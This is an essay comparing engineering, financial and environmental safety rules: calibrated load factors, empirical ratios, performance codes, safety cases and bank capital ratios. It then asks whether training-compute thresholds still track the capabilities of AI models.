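At first, engineers chose partial factors mostly by judgement. Calibration means choosing them so that designs that follow the rule reach a target reliability. *Load and Resistance Factor Design for Steel* (Ravindra and Galambos, 1978) described a calibrated set of rules for steel buildings. But a modern building usually contains several materials, and if the steel, concrete and timber committees each calibrated their own load factors, a designer might have to use three different factors for the same snow load.

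In the summer of 1979, Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell met at the National Bureau of Standards to produce one set of load factors for all common building materials. Their report appeared in June 1980.

They began by calculating β for beams, columns and walls that just met the codes of the time. This required data on how strong real structures were. For a common type of steel beam, for example, tests showed an average strength 2% higher than the formula predicted, and the steel itself was 5% stronger than its specification. The dimensions were right on average. Together these give

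1.02 × 1.05 × 1.00 = 1.07

so the average beam was 7% stronger than its nominal strength. The three sources of variation were 6%, 10% and 5%, which combine to √(6² + 10² + 5²), or about 13%.

The group combined such figures with statistics on loads. It used a more advanced version of the β formula, which can handle quantities that do not follow a bell curve. The results were very uneven:

| Structure designed under the 1979 rules | Typical β |
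|---|---|
| Brick wall, inspected workmanship | 7.4 |
| Brick wall, uninspected workmanship | 4.7 |
| Factory-made prestressed concrete beam | 3.6 |
| Reinforced concrete beam | 2.8 |
| Steel beam | 2.5 |
| Glued timber beam | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Steel beam, earthquake in Boston | 2.0 |
| Steel beam, earthquake in Los Angeles | 1.5 |

All but the last two rows are for a building's own weight plus people and furniture.

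Two designs for the same beam could also differ widely under a single specification. Galambos worked through the design of a floor beam with two 28-foot spans. The permissible-stress part of the 1978 American steel specification led to a beam weighing 62 pounds per foot, with a β of 5.6. An alternative part of the same specification allowed a beam weighing 50 pounds per foot, with a β of 3.5. The first beam used 24% more steel, and the designer could not learn from either method how much reliability it provided.

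### Choosing the target

The group set its targets close to the values it kept finding in ordinary designs. The targets were 3.0 for a building's own weight combined with either snow or people and furniture, 2.5 when wind was the main variable load, and 1.75 for earthquakes.

The group kept the lower targets for wind and earthquakes because existing buildings seemed to perform well enough, perhaps because walls and neighbouring members share the force of wind in ways the calculations left out. It had not found that people would accept more deaths from earthquakes than from snow. The report said the profession should show that its wind and earthquake calculations were cautious, explain why lower targets were appropriate, show that the margins for other loads were higher than necessary, or raise the margins for wind and earthquakes. It left that choice to a wider debate.

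Designers were more likely to adopt a code based on accepted practice because it produced familiar buildings, and those buildings had already stood through many winters. That record is weaker evidence for rare loads, since most buildings have never been through a severe earthquake. Relying on accepted practice also carries over any error in the old level of safety. If designers had used far too much concrete for 50 years, β would be high and so would the target.

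The group still made safety more consistent across designs. Even without knowing the ideal level of reliability, it could see that two beams serving the same purpose should have similar levels.

### From the target to the factors

No short list of factors can reach the target exactly for every mixture of loads. The group therefore looked for factors that came close across many mixtures. For each one, it calculated the nominal strength that would give the target β and the strength that a proposed set of factors would require. It then chose factors to make this sum as small as possible:

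sum of p × (strength needed for the target − strength the factors require)²

Here *p* is how much each mixture of loads counts, based on how common the group thought it was. For steel, cases in which the load from people and furniture was twice the building's own weight counted for 35% of the total. For reinforced concrete, which is heavier, cases in which that load was half the building's weight counted for 45%. These percentages were the group's best estimates and did not rest on extensive data. Squaring the difference penalizes a beam that is too strong as much as one that is too weak by the same amount, although a beam that is too weak can kill people.

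The group then adjusted the results. The best factor by calculation for a building's own weight was about 1.1, but the group doubted that engineers would accept such a low number and used 1.2. It wanted a single factor to cover both snow and the weight of people and furniture, found that 1.6 and 1.7 would both work, and chose 1.6. It also found that designers could almost ignore snow when checking a building's resistance to earthquakes, but included a small amount as a precaution.

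For wind that opposes a building's weight, as at Ferrybridge, the group accepted a target of only 2.0. A wind factor of 1.5 would have come closest to the ordinary wind target of 2.5, but it would have been stricter than existing practice, so the group recommended 1.3. In the example of 100 units of weight and 80 of uplift, a factor of 1.5 would require the wall to resist 30 units of tension instead of 14.

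The committees for individual materials could still choose their own targets and resistance factors. In an illustrative calculation for brick walls, a target of 7.5 leads to a resistance factor (φ) of 0.22, and a target of 5.0 leads to a φ of 0.41. At the lower target, a wall carrying the same load needs only a little over half as much nominal strength.

The American load standard adopted the factors in 1982. According to NIST, they remained essentially unchanged for the next two decades, and code writers in several other countries adopted similar load combinations.

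### The European targets

The Eurocode sets a target β of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings such as houses and offices, or 4.7 over one year. If the bell-curve formula applied exactly, these values would mean failure probabilities of about 1 in 14,000 over 50 years and about 1 in 770,000 in any one year. The two targets are consistent because a building that stands for 50 years is exposed to the one-year risk 50 times.

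The target also depends on the consequences of failure. It is 4.3 over 50 years for a concert hall and 3.3 for a greenhouse. One way to reach these levels is to multiply the load factors by 1.1 for the concert hall and by 0.9 for the greenhouse. But for the most important buildings, other measures are generally preferred under the standard, such as having a separate organisation check the design. A larger load factor gives little protection if the designer has left out a load.

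BSI notes that most of the European factors came mainly from "a long experience of building tradition", rather than from calculations that started with the target of 3.8. Beckmann describes how, in the 1960s, the European concrete committee used some statistics on materials to derive factors of about 1.5 for concrete and 1.15 for steel reinforcement. It then chose a load factor of about 1.5 so that new structures would be about as safe as old ones. Beckmann thought the result was no more rational than the method it replaced, and helped with a British research project that tried to calculate better factors.

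Later studies have checked how well the European factors meet the target. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* (Hormigón y Acero, 2025) calculates β for a large set of design situations. The average β generally exceeds the target, but the results vary widely and a significant share fall short. In *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*, Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025) report that engineers are still discussing both the targets and the factors for the next generation of the codes.

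### Why the probabilities are only notional

A β of 1.75, the American earthquake target, corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 25 over 50 years. "Failure" here means that a single beam or column reaches the limit of its calculated strength. The rest of the building may still hold up, so engineers did not expect one building in 25 to collapse. The probability is also only as accurate as the statistics and simplifications behind it. Engineers call such a figure notional, meaning that they use it to compare designs, not to forecast how often structures will fail.

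The choice of method can change β even when the data stay the same. The National Bureau of Standards report calculates β for one steel beam in several ways. The simpler methods give values from 3.97 to 5.26, depending on whether the engineer compares forces or stresses and whether the formula uses the difference between strength and load or their ratio. Taken literally, these values imply failure probabilities that differ by a factor of about 500. The advanced method gives 5.14 regardless of how the engineer writes the problem down, but it still needs assumptions about loads that nobody has measured for long enough.

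The American and European targets also look further apart than the rules built around them. Over 50 years, a β of 3.0 corresponds to about 1 failure in 740, and a β of 3.8 to about 1 in 14,000. Yet for a floor with 50 units of its own weight and 50 of people and furniture, the factored loads are almost the same:

United States: 1.2 × 50 + 1.6 × 50 = 140

Eurocode: 1.35 × 50 + 1.5 × 50 = 142.5

The two systems define loads and strengths differently, so we can't conclude from the targets alone that European floors are 19 times safer.

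Human error is a further reason not to read β as a failure rate. The calculation assumes that the designer did the sums correctly and that the builder followed the drawings. Beckmann estimated that the actual risk of failure was about ten times the calculated risk, because of gross mistakes and unforeseen events. By Beckmann's figures, structural failure still killed only about one person in ten million a year, compared with about one in 10,000 for accidents at home.

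The low death rate is good evidence that the codes as a whole, together with the inspections and professional habits that support them, keep people safe. It cannot show whether 3.0 was a better target than 2.8 or 3.3, because failures are too rare and too many of them have other causes.

### Where the factors apply

The 1980 factors are for buildings and similar structures. The group excluded traffic on bridges and sudden loads inside nuclear reactor containments, and it did not study the light timber frames common in American houses. Older rules of thumb had similar limits, and designers of some bridges and walls exceeded them. For an unusual structure, an engineer may have to identify the ways it could fail and decide how safe it should be, which a code committee has already done for an ordinary office.

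The factors also depend on how a code defines its loads. Suppose a country's standard snow load falls from 100 to 80 because officials start using the worst snow expected in a shorter period. With the same factor of 1.6, designers would plan for a load of 128 instead of 160, although the weather had not changed. The committee would have to raise the factor to 2.0 to keep the same margin.

American engineers later did a separate calibration for highway bridges. *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications* revisits that work and finds that the best load and resistance factors are about 10% lower than those in the bridge code. Bridges designed with the revised factors would need about the same strength as before, because lower load factors reduce the required strength and lower resistance factors increase it by about the same amount. An engineer who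 adopted the new load factors but kept the old resistance factors would design a bridge about 10% weaker than either complete set requires.

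## What other industries learned from each kind of rule

The engineers who calibrated structural factors for buildings excluded bridges, because a number that suits one group of structures may not suit another. Other industries have learned what happens when people apply a number to cases it wasn't set for or design around it, and when regulators replace numbers with required outcomes or plans.

### A bridge that passed its checks

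The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, opened on 1 July 1940 and collapsed four months later in a wind of 42 miles per hour. Its main span was 2,800 feet long, the girders along its deck were 8 feet deep, and its cables hung 39 feet apart:

2,800 ÷ 8 = 350

2,800 ÷ 39 ≈ 72

*Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, by Washington State's transport department (WSDOT), calls the second ratio unprecedented. The state's engineer, Clark Eldridge, first designed a bridge with trusses 25 feet deep, at an estimated cost of $11 million. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *Galloping Gertie, Part 1* (2022), the federal agency that was to help pay for it apparently thought this excessive, and the state hired the designer Leon Moisseiff, who replaced the trusses with much shallower girders.

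Three engineers reviewed Moisseiff's design in August 1938. They had no time to check the stresses in the cables and trusses, and wrote that they had "full confidence in Mr. Moisseiff". They acknowledged that the width ratio was unprecedented but saw no cause for concern. They believed recent theory had shown that the ratio was limited only by how far the deck could sway sideways before drivers became uncomfortable, and thought the span could be even longer at the same width. Another reviewer, who admitted to being unqualified to check the main span's design, suggested widening the bridge if the cost was reasonable.

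These checks treated wind as a force that pushes a deck sideways. At Tacoma the deck began to twist, which changed the airflow so that the wind reinforced the twisting, a process called torsional flutter. Engineers still disagree about parts of the explanation, but the designers had not considered this kind of failure. As at Ferrybridge, a safety factor in the wrong place could not make up for the omission. WSDOT says the design fully met the requirements of the theory accepted at the time.

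The depth ratio alone would not have revealed the danger. Brady notes in *The 30 year failure cycle* that the George Washington Bridge in New York had a similar ratio of span to depth. But its deck weighed 31,000 pounds per foot, against less than 6,000 at Tacoma, and a heavy deck is much harder for the wind to move. A designer who copied only the ratio would have left out much of what made the George Washington Bridge safe.

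Tacoma is a weak case against fixed numbers, because the reviewers relied on a theory to justify going beyond the usual proportions and did not apply a fixed limit on slenderness. A crude rule that no bridge may be much narrower or shallower than its predecessors would have stopped Moisseiff, and engineers who have studied Eldridge's conventional design believe it would still be standing. The US government now requires wind-tunnel tests of a model for every bridge built with federal money, which specifies what designers must investigate without fixing a shape.

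### How success leads designers too far

In 1977 Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents, focusing on several famous bridge failures. They argued that in each type of bridge, a factor that had mattered little in early examples came to matter a great deal as designers built longer or more slender versions, and the usual checks didn't include it. According to Brady, they thought engineers had gradually forgotten why each method worked and where it stopped being reliable.

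Suspension bridges show how this can happen. Nineteenth-century designers knew that wind destroyed light decks, so they added stiff trusses and extra cables. These worked so well that later designers stopped worrying about wind and gradually removed both. Similarly, the inspector who approved Britain's Dee Bridge in 1846 disliked its type of iron beam but virtually admitted that he had passed it because so many similar bridges were standing, as Henry Petroski recounts in American Scientist (2004). The bridge, the longest of its type at almost 100 feet, fell the next year.

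An AI compute threshold could also outlast the conditions that made it useful, if developers find other ways to make models more capable.

Sibly and Walker also noticed that the failures came about 30 years apart, but offered this only as a point for discussion. The pattern has not held up well as a forecast. In the 1990s Petroski expected the next failure around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge, in which cables run straight from the towers to the deck. No such disaster had happened by 2004. Petroski instead counted London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that swayed alarmingly under walkers in 2000 but did not collapse. Because so many different events could count as fulfilling the prediction, it is weak evidence for the pattern. The Tay Bridge, which fell in 1879, also fits the theory poorly, since none of its spans exceeded what engineers had built before and an official inquiry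 found it badly designed, built and maintained.

The account of how designers forget a method's limits is more convincing than the timetable. At Tacoma there were even direct warnings. Contractors noticed the deck moving while they were building it, and a federal field engineer refused to approve the finished bridge but was overruled. A professor then tested a model in a wind tunnel and recommended changes to the girders. The authorities had ordered the steel for those changes when the bridge fell.

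### The walls that outgrew their ratios

Masonry codes did contain fixed ratios. CMHA's *Empirical Design of Concrete Masonry Walls*, from an American trade association, traces "empirical design" back several centuries. Builders sized walls without steel reinforcement from proportions that had worked before. Biggs (2008), in *Designing Tall Masonry Walls*, gives the limits in the 2005 American code: an exterior wall's height could be at most 20 times its thickness if it was solid and carried a load, and 18 times otherwise. For a hollow wall 8 inches thick, the limit was

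18 × 8 inches = 144 inches, or 12 feet

The ratio did not account for block strength or mortar type, although the designer also had to check the compressive stress. Biggs calculates that, under a particular set of loads, an 8-inch wall with steel reinforcement could be 18 feet high using older engineering methods, and 28 feet high using newer methods and more steel. The comparison is a little unfair because the ratio was never meant for reinforced walls, but Biggs says that architects and engineers often applied it to all walls anyway.

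From 1980 to 1982, a group of engineers in Southern California tested whether taller walls were safe by building panels that exceeded the code's limits and loading them to imitate gravity, wind and earthquakes (Lai and Amrhein, 2007). Codes began to include strength-based methods for such walls in 1985.

The ratio could also be too permissive. A 12-foot wall that is fine in a sheltered town may be dangerous on a hurricane coast, so code writers restricted where designers could use the ratio. The 2003 edition of the International Building Code, a model that American states and cities adopt, barred empirical design where the basic wind speed exceeded 110 miles per hour, and limited it in earthquake zones. The 2006 edition complicated the method further by making designers check the building's height and the position of its loads.

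The American masonry code moved empirical design to an appendix in 2013, with a checklist of its limitations, according to Masonry Magazine's *2013 Changes in The Masonry Code*. The 2022 edition deleted the appendix. The Masonry Society's *About the MDG and the Masonry Code and Specification* (2023) and Bennett's *Upcoming Change to TMS 402/602* both record the deletion without explaining it. Growing restrictions on empirical design and better alternatives to it are plausible reasons, but there is no sign that a particular collapse prompted the change. Local law can lag behind the masonry code. A version of New York City's building code in American Legal Publishing's *Empirical Design of Masonry* still refers designers to the appendix.

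### Ships and firms that fitted the number

Designers at Tacoma outgrew the old proportions by accident. Shipbuilders exploited a rule on purpose. British ships paid various charges according to their tonnage, which officials estimated under a formula adopted in 1773:

tonnage = (length − 3/5 × breadth) × breadth × (breadth ÷ 2) ÷ 94

The formula leaves out depth because officials assumed that a ship was half as deep as it was broad, which saved them from measuring the hold. For example, a box-shaped hull 100 feet long, 25 feet broad and 12.5 feet deep would measure 283 tons. A box-shaped hull of the same length and volume, but 20 feet broad and about 15.6 feet deep, would measure 187 tons. The owner of the narrower ship could carry as much cargo and pay about a third less.

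Owners therefore had a reason to order narrow, deep ships, which tended to be slower and less stable, even though the rule was only meant to raise money. In 1854 Parliament adopted a system that measured internal volume, which was much closer to what officials cared about. It exempted spaces open to the weather, so builders put small, loosely covered openings in the decks of some ships to make large cargo spaces count as open. A 1969 international convention was designed to end that practice.

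French employers have responded to a numerical threshold in a similar way. Many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees, including duties to set up a works council and to prepare a formal plan before large layoffs. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a cluster just below 50 employees and too few firms just above. By comparing this pattern with the smooth distribution they would otherwise expect, they estimated that the rules were as costly to employers as a 2.3% tax on labour. They estimated the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

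The larger figure depends heavily on the economic model. How many firms really stayed small is also uncertain. In a 2022 policy note, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues found that the cluster was much weaker in payroll records than in the headcounts firms declared. Some employers apparently under-reported their headcount instead of limiting hiring. An inspector could catch those employers by checking payrolls, but would have no grounds to act against a firm that really stops hiring at 49.

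A threshold that determines whether a rule applies, such as fifty employees, can change behaviour even if it doesn't limit anything itself. The size of the effect depends on how burdensome it is to cross the threshold.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

To avoid the drawbacks of prescriptive rules, New Zealand adopted a performance-based building code, which came into force on 1 January 1993. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* explains that the government hoped to help the economy by making it easier for builders to innovate and work efficiently. The code required exterior walls to keep out water that could damage the building, but largely let builders decide how.

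Many builders of that period fixed smooth, plastered sheets directly to a timber frame, with no gap behind them. If the surface cracked or a window seal failed, water got in and could not drain or dry out. Many houses also had narrow eaves or none, which left the walls exposed to rain. From the late 1990s, builders often used untreated pine for the frames, which rotted quickly once wet. Buyers could not see these problems until the damage was serious.

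Mosley (2025) dates the crisis mainly to 1995–2004. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites an estimate of NZ$11.3 billion for the resulting liability.

People still argue about whether the performance-based code was to blame. An article in the trade magazine Building Today points out that no leaky building complied with the code, because the code required walls to keep water out. This must be right in a narrow sense, but it is a weak defence, because owners needed someone to find out that a wall would leak before they bought the building, and the code did not ensure that anyone would. Also, not all of the damage was due to builders' freedom to choose their methods. Official guidance under the code came to accept untreated pine in wall frames, and a builder who followed that guidance was using the prescriptive part of the system.

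Zuccollo and Hensen question the usual conclusion that performance-based law caused the failure. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* puts more weight on how the system dealt with unknowns. Local authorities enforced the code separately, and information about failures did not flow back well enough to correct it. Nobody was clearly responsible for identifying and analysing those failures. A council official who saw three rotting houses with a new kind of wall might blame three bad builders rather than the wall.

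In *Regulatory regimes and accountability* (2007), the political scientist Peter May examined rules based on results or management systems in building and fire safety, food safety and nuclear power. He found gaps in accountability at several levels and warned that they could let industry gain subtle influence over regulators. An official who no longer checks a list has to rely on someone's judgement, and often the only people with enough expertise work for the firms.

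The official inquiry thought the law needed reassessment, according to extracts Laxon edited for the New Zealand Herald. New Zealand kept a performance-based code but replaced the Building Act in 2004, tightened the official guidance on cladding and began licensing builders. Owners paid for much of the delay. Mosley argues that time limits on legal claims stopped some owners from recovering their losses and left the industry with weak incentives to improve.

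### The tests behind Grenfell's cladding

England's building regulations also relied on a broad requirement that the external walls of a building should "adequately resist the spread of fire". In June 2017 a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower in London spread to the cladding, climbed the building and killed 72 people. The cladding panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between two thin sheets of aluminium.

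The *Grenfell Tower Inquiry: Phase 2 Report* (2024) describes how such panels could seem acceptable. Official guidance used a rating called Class 0, which came from small tests that mostly showed how a product's surface reacted to fire. A metal-faced panel could do well on these tests despite its plastic core. The government learned from a large test in 2001 that panels of this type burned violently, but it kept the results confidential and did not tighten the guidance.

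Manufacturers made things worse by hiding facts about their fire tests. Arconic, which made the panels, knew from its own tests that they burned much more dangerously when bent into box shapes than when riveted flat, and it concealed this from the body that certified them. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, passed a full-scale fire test after adding fire-resistant boards to the test wall, then left those boards out of its description of the test. The inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold these products, and saw a conflict of interest in certifiers that depended on manufacturers for business.

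Designers could also rely on a desktop study, an engineering judgement in which a consultant used fire test results from one wall to predict how another would behave. This saves money if the walls are similar, but the consultant cannot learn from a confidential test and may be misled by a false description of a published one. The reasoning at Grenfell was even less careful. A fire consultant's draft report said that the refurbishment would have no adverse effect on external fire spread and that a later version would confirm this. The consultant never produced that version, and the local council's building inspectors approved the work.

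The government responded in 2018 by banning combustible materials in the external walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres tall. This prescriptive rule excludes some walls that a good engineer could make safe, but it is much harder to get around with a misleading test report. In 2022 Parliament added a duty to prepare safety cases for occupied high-rise blocks, under a new national regulator.

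### An emissions limit measured in a laboratory

American rules limited how much nitrogen oxide, a harmful exhaust gas, Volkswagen's diesel cars could emit per mile, but did not require a particular engine. Regulators measured the gas directly, so the requirement was clear.

Emissions tests took place in a laboratory, where the car's wheels turned on rollers in a standard pattern. As with car brakes, fixed conditions made the results comparable, but they also made the test easy to recognize. Volkswagen's software detected tests from clues such as the car's speed and the position of its steering wheel. It turned on the full emissions controls during a test and reduced them on the road.

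Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments. In their 2014 study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount and another 5 to 20 times. A third diesel, from a different manufacturer, generally stayed within the limit, which showed that the limit was achievable. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

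A limit on engine design might not have helped, because the cars already contained equipment that could control the gas. The weakness was that the company knew when the regulator was measuring. The European Union began requiring on-road emissions tests for new types of car in 2017.

### Safety cases on paper and at sea

A Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft had a recently completed safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died.

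Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems, the contractor that prepared it, had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified" without making this clear to its customer. The safety case rated the relevant fire hazard as improbable. Neither the military team that managed the aircraft nor QinetiQ, its independent adviser, examined the work properly. Most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the safety case as documentation of a conclusion they already held.

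The aircraft's long service was weak evidence that it was safe, because engineers had added the hot pipe and the refuelling equipment at different times, and each change could seem acceptable alone. A careful safety case was a good opportunity to notice the danger of combining them, and Haddon-Cave thought one would have prevented the accident. He still supported safety cases, but wanted shorter ones that the people operating the aircraft could understand and use.

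Britain's offshore oil industry is the usual example of safety cases working. In July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that others had removed a safety valve from its pipework. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry reported in 1990 that the operator had not managed its maintenance permits properly, and that government inspections had been too superficial to reveal this.

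Regulations in 1992 required every operator to submit a safety case and made it illegal to run an installation unless the regulator had accepted its safety case. The government had already moved responsibility for safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Operators also had to meet some specific requirements, such as providing a refuge where workers could survive a fire until they escaped. The reform changed the type of rule, the regulator and some of the equipment at roughly the same time.

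No fire or explosion on a British platform has since killed people on anything like the same scale. But such disasters were always rare. If they happened on average once every 25 years, the chance of having none in the 34 years after 1992 would be

e^(−34/25) ≈ 0.26

So there would be about a one in four chance of this good record even if the reforms had achieved nothing.

Smaller accidents provide more data. HSE's count of the more serious oil and gas leaks fell by about half between the turn of the century and the mid-2000s, which is encouraging because leaks can cause explosions. But HSE only began recording leaks systematically in October 1992, so there is no good comparison with the years before safety cases. And when HSE inspected nearly 100 installations from 2004 to 2007, it found widespread neglect of maintenance, even though it had accepted a safety case for every one. The evidence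 is consistent with safety cases helping, but it isn't enough to separate their effect from that of more capable inspectors, better equipment or the industry's fear of another Piper Alpha.

### Who finds out that a rule is failing

The offshore regulator could visit a platform and compare the safety case with the equipment there. The Nimrod team had a similar document and an independent adviser, but the adviser did not really test the contractor's claims. This suggests that having someone competent look for faults in a safety case matters more than whether the law requires one.

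That person also needs evidence that the company did not select. The researchers who caught Volkswagen chose the roads on which they tested its cars. At Grenfell, the people assessing the cladding relied mostly on tests that manufacturers had arranged, and a certifier who demanded awkward tests might have lost customers. An outside opinion that a company pays for is not independent if the company can choose a friendlier assessor.

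Finally, someone has to collect the failures and be able to change the rule. Masonry engineers tested walls beyond the old ratios and revised their code over decades. In New Zealand, houses failed faster than officials learned from them, and in England the government had a clear warning in 2001 but did not act on it. At Tacoma, the people studying the bridge's movements had the right idea, but the bridge collapsed before they could fix it.

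These lessons all come from a biased sample, because investigators write reports about disasters, not about the performance-based buildings that stayed dry or the prescriptive rules that prevented a fire. The cases can show how each kind of rule fails, but not how often. Comparing a simple number with a complicated one across both failures and survivors would help to estimate the failure rates.

### Two ways to measure a bank

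The 2008 financial crisis made it possible to compare the two kinds of rule in banking. A bank's capital is, roughly, the part of its funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose money. Regulators measure it against the bank's assets in two ways. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio gives safer assets less weight, so a bank that holds them needs less capital.

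Suppose that two banks each have $1,000 billion of assets:

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Government bonds, weighted at 0% | $300 billion | None |
| Highly rated mortgage securities, weighted at 20% | $600 billion | None |
| Business loans, weighted at 100% | $100 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Risk-weighted assets | $220 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Capital | $22 billion | $80 billion |
| Risk-weighted ratio | 10% | 8% |
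| Leverage ratio | 2.2% | 8% |

Bank A looks safer on the risk-weighted measure, but if its mortgage securities are worth 4% less than expected, it loses $24 billion and has no capital left.

In *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), a speech to central bankers, Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England tested whether the leverage ratio or the risk-weighted ratio better predicted bank failure. They used both ratios for about 100 of the world's largest banks at the end of 2006. The leverage ratio was a statistically significant predictor of which banks later failed, and the risk-weighted ratio was not.

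One possible explanation for why the risk-weighted ratio, the more detailed measure, did worse is that it relied on many estimates made from too little data. A large bank might need to estimate thousands of quantities and do more than 200 million calculations to find its ratio. Many of the estimates came from a few calm years of data, which contained little information about crises. A complicated formula can fit those years closely and still predict the next ones badly. Many large banks also used their own models to set the weights, which gave them the opportunity and a motive to make assets look safe.

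The result is striking, but it comes from one crisis and a fairly small group of banks. Most countries outside North America did not impose a leverage ratio at the time, so most of the banks had little reason to manipulate it. A measure that works well while few people are trying to satisfy it may work less well once the law requires it.

Defenders of risk weights predict that banks would take more risk if every asset required the same amount of capital. If the law requires $4 of capital for every $100 of assets, a bank needs the same $4 whether it buys government bonds or makes speculative loans. The loans pay more interest, so a bank at the limit would have a reason to sell the bonds and make the loans, which would increase its risk without changing its capital ratio.

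Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2017) tested this prediction on European banks in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*. As predicted, banks affected by the new leverage requirement took more risk, but the increase was small, and the extra capital they had to hold outweighed it.

International rules now use both measures, with a minimum leverage ratio of 3% as a backstop. The leverage limit constrains a bank that accumulates supposedly low-risk assets, and the risk-weighted limit constrains one that switches to risky loans. Both ratios can still leave out the same losses. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank in California reported a leverage ratio of about 8% and a risk-weighted ratio of about 12%, both well above the minimum. Rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds by about $15 billion, nearly as much as its capital, but the rules let it leave out losses on bonds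 it intended to keep until they were repaid. The bank failed in March 2023 after depositors noticed the losses.

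## Whether compute and pretraining loss still track what models can do

A compute threshold can fail if models gain ability from sources that add little or nothing to the compute count. Silicon Valley Bank's two capital requirements failed in a similar way. The bank met both because neither counted the fall in the value of its bonds. Supporters of compute as a first filter expected dangerous abilities to appear first in the models with the most training compute. Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published internal figures that test this expectation, and OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit on pretraining loss rather than compute.

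### How ability rises without more training compute

Developers can improve a model's design, its data or the training procedure so that each operation achieves more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from later the same year, uses 37 billion parameters on each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

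That is less than a tenth of Llama's total. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Llama 127.7 points and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 136.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Llama is above the European threshold of 10²⁵, while the higher-scoring DeepSeek-V3 is below it. One pair of models can't establish a trend, and Llama took a lot of compute for its ability because it used every parameter on every token.

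Developers also train models after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In one method, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the training procedure rewards successful attempts. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift from ever larger pretraining runs towards this method. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used ten times more pretraining compute, but the company quietly retired it, while reinforcement learning produced o1, o3 and GPT-5. The European rules count the compute used for reinforcement learning. But the scaling laws behind compute thresholds describe pretraining, so they are little help in predicting how much ability a developer gains from each operation of reinforcement learning.

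A model can also do more computation when somebody uses it. OpenAI's o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and letting such a model reason for ten times as long takes roughly ten times as much computation. None of this computation counts as training. Models learn to use the extra reasoning well partly through reinforcement learning, so it is hard to say how much the training and the extra reasoning each contribute.

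A small model can learn from a stronger one's outputs. Microsoft trained Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, on about 10 trillion tokens, including text generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The usual formula for training compute gives about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a 45th of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, yet the two models score within a few points of each other on Epoch's index. The formula leaves out the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4o.

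According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which may have caused it, though the timing doesn't prove this. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) uses "pretraining frontier" to mean the level of ability that developers can reach by scaling up pretraining alone. It warns that development through methods like these could make frontier AI more diffuse and harder to regulate, and advises governments to require more transparency and look for other technical bottlenecks they could monitor.

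### What a fixed threshold admits after three years

A 2024 estimate was that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of pretraining performance about every eight months. Over three years, the requirement would halve 4.5 times:

2^(36/8) = 2^4.5 ≈ 22.6

A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of that period would be about as capable as one trained with 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the start. The 10²⁶ threshold dates from October 2023, so by late 2026 a model at the threshold would be more capable than one in 2023 by roughly this margin. To keep covering models as capable as those it would have covered in 2023, officials would have had to lower the threshold to about 4.4 × 10²⁴, less than half the European threshold.

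The result depends heavily on the halving time. After three years, the factor would be about 147 with a halving time of five months, but about 6 with a halving time of 14 months. The estimate also covers only pretraining, so it leaves out gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

Lowering the threshold this fast would soon bring in developers it was meant to spare. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $3 million, and after three more years of chips getting cheaper, it would cost a little over $1 million. If an ability is dangerous, it is more concerning when it becomes cheaper to develop, but a regulator would have far more companies to supervise.

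Toner and Fist's two meanings of "frontier" now require opposite changes to the compute threshold. A threshold that marks a fixed level of danger has to fall as methods improve, while one that tracks the leading models has to rise if developers keep using more compute for each new generation. Anthropic's figures suggest that even the need for this increase is less certain than it looked.

### The Claude models below 10²⁶

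According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. These included some that had advanced the frontier, and some used considerably less.

A regulator could not fix this by counting more of the training. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes McCandlish's clarification that the figures already include reinforcement learning and other later training.

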